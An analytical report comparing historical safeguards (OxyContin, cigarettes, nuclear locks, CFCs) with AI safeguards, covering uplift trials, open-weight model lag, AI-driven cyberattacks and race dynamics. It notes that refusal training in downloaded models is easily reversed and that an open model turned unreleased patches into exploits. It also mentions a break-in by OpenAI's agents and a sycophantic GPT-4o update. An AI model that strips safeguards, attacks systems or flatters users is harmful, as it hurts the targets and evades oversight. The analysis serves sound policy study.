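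Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had similar heroin death rates and trends. From 2011, heroin deaths rose more in the states with high misuse. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, the researchers estimate 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which makes a broader change in opioid policy a less likely explanation. Applied to the whole country, the estimates imply that the new pill may account for up to 80% of the increase in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. The researchers found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

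In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018), Evans, Lieber and Power reached a similar result mainly by comparing periods. They treated each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point, fitting one curve to the months before it and another to the months after it, to find where the trend changed most sharply. That month was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn at that time.

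They also divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the change. This comes close to an experiment on substitution, because every state got the same new pill but heroin was easier to find in some than in others. In states with a lot of oxycodone and little heroin, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change. In states with a lot of both, that growth didn't slow and may have sped up slightly.

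Evans and colleagues summarise the national result as one heroin death for each opioid death prevented. This claims more than their statistics support, because they could not rule out one-for-one replacement but did not show that the numbers matched exactly.

The later results look worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) followed the same states to 2017, by which time dealers were mixing fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, into heroin and cocaine. Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill had added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people by 2013 and 8.7 by 2017. The second figure compares the country with a hypothetical one in which nobody had misused OxyContin, and they caution that this may extrapolate too far from the data. Still, overdoses grew much faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

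Some researchers doubt that the new pill explains so much. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, a qualitative study, calls the evidence on causes mixed and cites work that places the switch to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007, but point out that an earlier start can't explain the abrupt change in trend in 2010. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation*, found that some people moved to a legal substitute instead of heroin.

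In 2010 there was already reason to worry that blocked users could get the same help elsewhere. But the question of whether they can, as usually put, covers only how many people find a substitute, and here the substitute was also deadlier. Suppose that 100 people misuse a pill, that a new version stops 40 of them, and that half of those 40 turn to a drug twice as likely to kill them. Misuse of the pill falls by 40%, but expected deaths stay the same. If the other drug were three times as deadly, expected deaths would rise by 20%.

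In September 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed a decade of data on the new OxyContin pill. They concluded that it appeared to have reduced snorting and injecting, but saw no clear evidence that it had reduced overdoses or deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). A safeguard can therefore pass a test of whether it blocks the act without reducing the harm.

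*Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examines Purdue's motive for making the pill, using more than 80 internal documents that became public through lawsuits. In 2004 a court ruled that Purdue couldn't enforce several OxyContin patents, which made a cheaper generic version possible. Purdue and its consultants at McKinsey then explored a crush-resistant pill as a way to protect sales. One consultant warned that it wouldn't keep generics out unless the FDA required every oxycodone pill to resist tampering. Purdue won its patent case on appeal in 2006 and slowed work on the pill, then took it up again when regulators became stricter.

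DiMario and colleagues acknowledge that their documents are incomplete and that they can't rule out other explanations. If they are right, commercial motives help explain why the pill came out in 2010 rather than several years earlier. Those motives don't explain why total deaths failed to fall, because heroin would still have been on sale if a company devoted to public health had released the same pill.

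### Cigarettes that test well

In the 1950s, studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers found that tobacco tar caused cancer when they painted it on the backs of mice. Many smokers couldn't or wouldn't quit, so public health authorities reasoned that cigarettes with less tar would cause less cancer. Manufacturers added filters, many with rows of tiny holes in the paper around them. When someone takes a puff, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke.

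Laboratories measured tar with a smoking machine. In the international standard test, the machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute and leaves the holes open. If half the air in each puff comes in through the holes, the machine draws only 17.5 millilitres through the burning tobacco. A smoker who covers the holes with her lips and takes a 55-millilitre puff draws all of it through the tobacco, about three times as much as the machine does.

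Smokers did this because they were addicted to nicotine. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) describes how people who switched to these brands took larger and faster puffs, inhaled more deeply, blocked the holes or smoked more cigarettes a day. Since smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, smokers who kept their nicotine intake up also took in about as much tar as before. Blood tests showed little or no relationship between a brand's nicotine rating and how much nicotine its smokers absorbed.

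The evidence on disease took longer to interpret. Early studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. But two large American Cancer Society studies, done more than 20 years apart, showed that smokers' risk of lung cancer had risen over that time, even though machine-measured tar had fallen sharply. The increase remained after researchers adjusted for how much and how long people smoked.

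The National Cancer Institute suggests two reasons why the early studies looked better. People who chose "light" brands were often worried about their health, so they may have been more likely to quit later. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hid the harm to anyone who smoked more after switching. The institute concluded that the evidence as a whole did not show that 50 years of design changes had reduced disease.

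A more recent experiment shows how much tar readings depend on the test. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) reports two kinds of machine test on 24 varieties of cigarette bought in Australia. On the standard test, which the industry favours, varieties with more ventilation gave off less tar. On a more intensive test, with larger and more frequent puffs and the ventilation holes blocked, ventilation made no significant difference, and tar readings were 268% higher overall.

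Manufacturers knew early on that the machine readings differed from what smokers inhaled. According to the National Cancer Institute, they found that smokers abandoned cigarettes that delivered less nicotine. They responded by designing cigarettes that gave low readings on the machine but a full dose to anyone who puffed harder, and they put the ventilation holes where lips and fingers could easily cover them. They also aimed "light" brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting. The supposed safeguard probably harmed those smokers, because they switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting, which would have protected them.

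Tobacco companies also had an interest in not selling safer cigarettes. Company documents describe filters that could remove particular poisons, and tobacco treated with palladium to reduce the cancer-causing substances in smoke, but the companies never developed these ideas into products with proven benefits. To advertise a safer cigarette, a manufacturer would have had to admit that its existing cigarettes were dangerous, which the whole industry denied.

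The question about motive fits this case better than any other. The question about legitimate use also points to a serious limit, since ordinary smoking caused the harm, not some abuse that a designer could block. It is less clear whether that limit was absolute, because a filter that removed certain poisons but left the nicotine might have helped somewhat. The companies had little reason to find out.

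Smokers got the same thing from the same cigarette, so asking whether they could get it elsewhere would have missed what happened. The mistake was in *d*, the formula's term for the share of attempts that the safeguard blocks. The machine made *d* look high, but for most smokers it was close to zero.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960, members of the US Congress who toured NATO bases in Europe saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop the crews from taking off with them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO. These locks, called permissive action links, interrupt the circuits that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. Later versions shut down after a few wrong guesses, and engineers placed the lock deep inside the weapon so that anyone trying to bypass it would probably disable the bomb.

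A permissive action link is a form of access control. It keeps the decision to use a nuclear weapon with the people who hold the codes, though it doesn't make the explosion smaller. A thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting alone would have a bomb that doesn't work. None of them could easily get another, because making one takes highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The lock also works when only one country uses it, so the United States could secure its bombs whether or not the Soviet Union did the same.

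When a president orders an attack, commanders receive the codes and the lock opens, as its designers intended. The locks therefore don't reduce the danger of a deliberate nuclear war. They don't limit the number of weapons either. The United States stockpile grew from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The later reductions came from treaties, the end of the Cold War and governments deciding that they needed fewer weapons.

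The effect of the locks is hard to measure. Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but that includes weapons without such locks, among them American submarine missiles for most of the Cold War and British bombs. Guards, rules requiring two people to act together, and crew discipline may have been enough. The case for the locks rests mostly on how they work, and there is no comparison like the one between states for OxyContin.

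A lock also works only if its owner wants to use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the US Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes couldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, commanders disabled a working safeguard because they cared more about speed than about preventing unauthorised launches. Uber's engineers also disabled a safeguard when they switched off their test car's emergency braking.

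### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They don't burn and are barely toxic, which made them much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. This could happen even if every refrigerator worked properly and every owner used it as intended.

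A safeguard could still reduce this harm, because people wanted cold food and the gas was only a means to it. If every manufacturer switched to a harmless gas, the damage would stop and the refrigerators would still run. The obstacle was that any manufacturer switching alone would pay for new chemicals and equipment while its competitors went on selling the cheap, familiar product.

In the late 1970s the United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans. World production fell for a while, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted further rules for years but supported international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell the replacements, and a worldwide rule would create a market for them.

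The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Governments soon tightened it, requiring rich countries to stop nearly all production and use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a fund to help pay for the change.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They also had to ban imports from those countries of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that hoped to profit by making CFCs after everyone else had stopped would have lost most of its customers. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

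World consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001, and was close to zero by 2010. These figures weight each gas by how much ozone it destroys. The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so world consumption is nearly the same as world production.

The first replacements still destroyed some ozone, and later ones, though harmless to ozone, were powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those too. There was also some cheating. After 2012, scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC and traced a large part of them to eastern China. The emissions fell within a few years of the discovery. The rule worked partly because anyone with the right instruments could detect banned gases in the air.

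### How well the tests fit

The table gives the answers each case suggests. The two kinds of nuclear use have separate rows because the locks work against only one of them.

| Safeguard and harm | Harm remains if it works as intended? | Legitimate use continues? | Same thing available elsewhere? | Works if one adopts it? | Controller wants to prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crush-resistant pill, overdoses | Partly | Yes | Yes, often in a deadlier form | Only where substitutes are scarce | Partly |
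| Ventilated cigarette, disease | Yes | Yes, but it causes the harm | Yes, from the same cigarette | No | No |
| Coded lock, unauthorised use | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Usually |
| Coded lock, ordered use | Yes | Yes, and it causes the harm | Not relevant | No | No |
| Replacement gas, ozone loss | No | Yes | Yes, until the treaty | No | Not at first |

The question about substitutes has the best support. Evans and colleagues compared places that had the same safeguard but different access to heroin, and the results differed in the expected direction. The CFC case gives weaker support to the question about acting alone, because the treaty arrived at about the same time as better replacements and stronger evidence of ozone loss. The locks only illustrate the first two questions, since it is obvious without data that a lock that opens for its owner can't stop its owner.

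Requiring every company to make its opioid pills hard to crush would have removed some substitutes for OxyContin, but heroin dealers would have ignored the rule. The Montreal Protocol succeeded against sellers who had factories, export markets and governments that could inspect them. Addiction treatment might have done more against illegal sellers, because it reduces demand.

The answers also look more obvious now than they did at the time. In 2010 the best precedent for a tamper-resistant opioid was Talwin, another painkiller. DiMario and colleagues describe how its manufacturer added a second drug in 1982 to block the high from injecting it. Misuse fell steeply, and officials regarded the change as a success. It later became unclear how much of the fall was due to cheaper heroin. Someone applying the five questions in 2010 with Talwin in mind could reasonably have expected the new OxyContin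 to save lives, and hardly anyone would have predicted the spread of fentanyl.

The question about motive is especially easy to answer afterwards. The most revealing evidence about cigarettes and OxyContin comes from internal documents that courts made public years later. In the 1960s, the public health authorities who recommended low-tar cigarettes didn't have those documents, and they trusted the machine's measurements. These four cases are also famous because their outcomes were so clear. A fair trial of the tests would need cases that someone chose and judged before knowing their outcomes.

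Unlike any of the four products, an AI model can be copied at almost no cost. A heroin dealer has to buy and transport every gram, and a country that wants another bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. But one person who posts an open-weight model online can supply anyone who has a computer powerful enough to run it, so substitutes for a blocked model could spread much faster than heroin did. Copies also leave no trace in the air, so a treaty on models would be harder to check than one on CFCs.

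On the other hand, when a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it for every user at once. Purdue had to wait for pharmacies to use up their stock. According to Alpert and colleagues, the old pill still made up 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011, five months after the last shipment, and 0.6% that December. A developer can also keep records of what people ask, whereas Purdue couldn't see who was crushing its pills. A developer that checks those records can more easily notice when a safeguard passes its tests but fails in practice, as the ventilated cigarette did.

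The same control lets a developer weaken a safeguard overnight, perhaps without its users noticing. The developer loses that control over any copy someone downloads. A downloaded copy is more like the old pills still on pharmacy shelves, except that pharmacies eventually ran out of the pills, while the copy can be used indefinitely.

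## Whether people who are blocked get the same help elsewhere

A safeguard prevents only the harm that requires more help than people could get from alternatives such as a downloaded model, a web search or a textbook. Comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet shows how much uplift AI provides as a whole, which is the most that safeguards on all models together could remove. Researchers have to compare a leading developer's model with the best unprotected model to find out what that developer's safeguard achieves.

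### A laboratory trial with novices

Most public studies of uplift in biology have asked people to plan experiments on paper, and the few in real laboratories were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools.

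The five tasks together modelled how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. Researchers use this virus to carry genes into cells, and it isn't known to cause disease. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

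The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed, the models of that time clearly didn't enable most novices to do this work. Whether they made any difference is much less clear, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and they calculate that the trial ended up with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

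The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.42 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

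These figures can be used to estimate roughly what share of novices' successes perfect safeguards on every model could have prevented. If AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42, then 1 − 1/1.42, or about 30%, of the successes among novices with AI would not have happened without it. The share runs from zero at the bottom of the range to 62% at the top.

The participants' conversations with the models help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

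This evidence doesn't settle what later models can do. Some of the obstacles were model errors, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer errors. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. People may also have become better at getting useful answers. But the tasks were easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

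Trials like this will probably always lag behind the models. This one was published six months after its last session. Two months after that, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that scores about as high as GPT-5 on the general capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the most important alternative for a blocked user, because their developers can't refuse anyone who has a copy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the current best open-weight model on a scale that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

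The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an average over several months is more informative than a single measurement. Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete.

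The gap in hacking ability seems to be somewhat larger. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute tested leading models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks, and estimated that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for October.

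| Source | What the tests measure | Period | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range is wide because the lag depended on task length. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched one released nearly seven months before. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the newer open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. A real break-in is more like the long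 test, so the longer lag is probably the better guide, although AISI has fewer long tests and treats them as weaker evidence.

Open-weight models still lag behind closed ones. Raschka finds that several major open-weight releases since 2024 came out roughly two to six months behind. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. That gap narrowed, but AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it has broadly held since July. The models that anyone can download also keep getting more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good at simulated attacks as the closed Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026.

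All these measurements start from the day a closed model became public, but Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. None of the tests measures the ability to make a biological weapon, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

### Safeguards inside a downloaded model

The gap matters more because safeguards mostly don't work on downloaded copies. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. In its 2026 tests of hacking ability, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this did not stop them.

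Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments in biology showed, but developers can't realistically filter out programming skill. The best available protection for open-weight models is therefore likely to help least against cyberattacks.

AISI thinks that combining measures in training, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk from open-weight models, though none guarantees safety. It also lists benefits of these models. For example, a hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Any measure that prevented a model's release would also prevent these benefits.

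### What a delay is worth

At any moment, safeguards on the leading models mainly keep attackers from using abilities that those models gained in roughly the previous three to seven months. After that, an attacker can get similar help from an open-weight model. AISI describes this gap as time to prepare, the same idea as OpenAI's "defender's window".

The delay does more good if defenders use it to repair weak systems. If organisations repaired 10% of their remaining weak systems each month, 73% would still be weak after three months and 53% after six, so a longer delay would leave attackers with fewer targets when they caught up. If nobody repaired anything, the safeguard would only postpone the attacks, though that would still help the people who would have been victims in the meantime.

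Some defenders are using the time to fix flaws in their software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers a speech by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

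But a fix protects nobody until people install it, and a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tested this with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model took security fixes that the developers of the Firefox web browser had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster therefore isn't enough if updates still arrive slowly. Hospitals are a particular worry because they cannot change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can, according to Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

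### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

By November 2026, attackers were already using the alternatives. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes an NCSC blog post about attacks since September. Attackers were targeting real organisations with software built to test an organisation's defences by having AI agents look for ways in. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to how widely available this software is, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models that run on a company's servers.

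The NCSC stressed that the attacks were of a familiar kind. The agents exploited weaknesses such as a forgotten password or key, using tools that a typical attacker already had. They worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run in large numbers. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though future versions may be quieter. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

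A model from several months ago is good enough for attacks such as trying a forgotten key, so stricter refusals by the leading models would probably prevent few of them. But when someone resells access to a model, the model still runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can look for accounts that behave like resellers and close them.

The NCSC's account doesn't prove that safeguards drove the attackers to open models, since they could have chosen those models for price alone. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, but someone attacking thousands of badly protected systems may not care.

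The size of the rise is uncertain too. In early November, British officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the agency reported the "marked rise", though Martin's account includes no count. Some of the reported rise may come from organisations getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

An AI agent that attacks a computer does the work itself, finds out quickly whether it succeeded, and can try again for very little money. In the laboratory trial, a person had to do the work by hand over several weeks, and a wrong DNA sequence could waste days. A hacker with many easy targets therefore loses little by switching to a slightly worse model, but a novice in a laboratory who can't recognise the model's mistakes may lose a lot. If so, safeguards on the leading models prevent a larger share of the harm AI adds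 in biology than in common cyberattacks, even if they block the same share of requests in both.

### Diversion or deterrence

Critics say blocking mostly sends people elsewhere. The measurements support part of this, since they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting access would help for only a few months. Blocking can also send defenders to other models. During the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

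Diversion can also make attackers harder to find. A developer that refuses a suspicious user can review the account's other requests. If a determined attacker switches to an open-weight model on their own computer, they get weaker help, but nobody else sees what they ask.

Supporters of safeguards answer that many people never switch to another model. Running a large open-weight model takes some skill and either equipment or a rented server, and these obstacles can discourage casual attackers and make careless ones more likely to get caught. This is plausible, but researchers can't easily count the people who gave up. The OxyContin case is a reason not to assume that most do. The two cases differ, though, because heroin was deadlier than the pill it replaced, while a substitute model is usually weaker than the one that refused.

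Their better argument is that the most serious harms may require the most capable model. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, which the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability". In AISI's December comparison, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest test. An attacker trying to break into a well-defended network therefore can't yet get equally good help from a downloadable model.

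This suggests developers should be strictest about abilities that only the newest models have, and relax some restrictions once open-weight models have the same abilities. If any downloaded model can explain a common software flaw, refusing to explain it mostly inconveniences honest programmers. In such cases, a developer may prevent more harm by answering the question and watching for accounts that start attacking real systems.

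## Whether a developer can afford to hold back alone

Customers pay most for the abilities that only the newest models have, so a developer that restricts those abilities gives up a lot of revenue. If it spends three months on extra tests, a rival may release an equally good model first. Developers cite this pressure as a reason they can't hold back alone. A simple mathematical model shows how this pressure can lead to disaster even when no developer wants one.

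### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

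A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing with µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to lower its safety, and then the first has a reason to lower its safety again.

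The teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.5. If one of them went down to 0.4, it would win more often, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.24 because its AI would fail too often. Raising its safety to 0.6 would also reduce its payoff to about 0.24. Both teams choosing 0.5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had kept complete safety.

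The same reasoning gives a formula for *n* teams. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now less safe in those cases, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value is above 1, every team chooses full safety. More rivals and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A higher µ makes it safer, because differences in capability then matter more than any speed a team can gain by reducing safety.

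Armstrong and colleagues also examine what happens when every team knows how capable the others are. The strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, and would prefer a nearly 30% chance of success to certain defeat. To remove that incentive, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

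In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. The table shows results from the formulas for all three versions, with µ set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
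| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

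### How far the model applies

The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because the race model simplifies how AI companies compete. It assumes one race with one winner, while real companies release new AI models every few months, and customers or courts can punish a careless company long before it causes a catastrophe. Companies can also make agreements, which the teams in the race model can't do, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and mergers as ways out of the race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model would let enmity differ between teams and let the race develop over time.

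The model's most important assumption here is that safety always slows a developer down. Some safeguards require very few resources, such as Anthropic's latest classifier system, which probably increases the computation needed to run an AI model by less than 1%. A developer gains almost nothing by leaving out a safeguard like that. In the race model, this is like having a high µ. Two teams that know nothing about each other's capability choose complete safety once µ reaches 2, even at full enmity. Competition is more likely to weaken safeguards that put a developer at a larger disadvantage, such as a long delay or a decision not to release a popular capability.

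The finding about information applies only to what teams know about each other's capability, so it doesn't support keeping safety measures secret. A company that wants its rivals to match its precautions has to let them see those precautions.

### The same pressure inside a company

The same pressure contributed to the fatal Uber crash of 2018. To avoid looking worse than competitors, Uber's engineers had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on the person behind the wheel to brake. Volvo later simulated variations of the crash, and the results suggested that its braking system would have avoided the collision in most of them. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it left the system on.

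OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is a milder case. On 25 April the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging their anger. OpenAI later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but trials with a small number of users had gone well, so OpenAI went ahead. It began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

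Nothing OpenAI published shows that fear of a particular rival drove this decision, so it is weaker evidence of racing than the Uber case. The company wanted users to like the product, and its measure of whether they did favoured flattery. In both cases, though, the company could have prevented the harm without a competitor's cooperation, because the harm came from its own product. Uber could have left a brake switched on, and OpenAI could have kept the old model while it investigated the testers' concern.

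### Promises that depend on rivals

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to them. A company that promises strong safeguards whatever happens may have to break that promise when a careless rival catches up. If it instead promises to be only as careful as everyone else, the least careful company sets the standard.

OpenAI tried to avoid both problems in its April 2025 framework. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but first it must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support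 that claim. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for new legal requirements in May and described the 2025 document as still the foundation of its approach.

If two companies both followed the last condition, neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's, which would prevent the repeated undercutting in the race model. But a third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than its own. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are more protective, and comparing two companies' safeguards is hard when much of the evidence is private.

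Anthropic changed its policy more. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how Anthropic widened an exception based on what competitors did. At first it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

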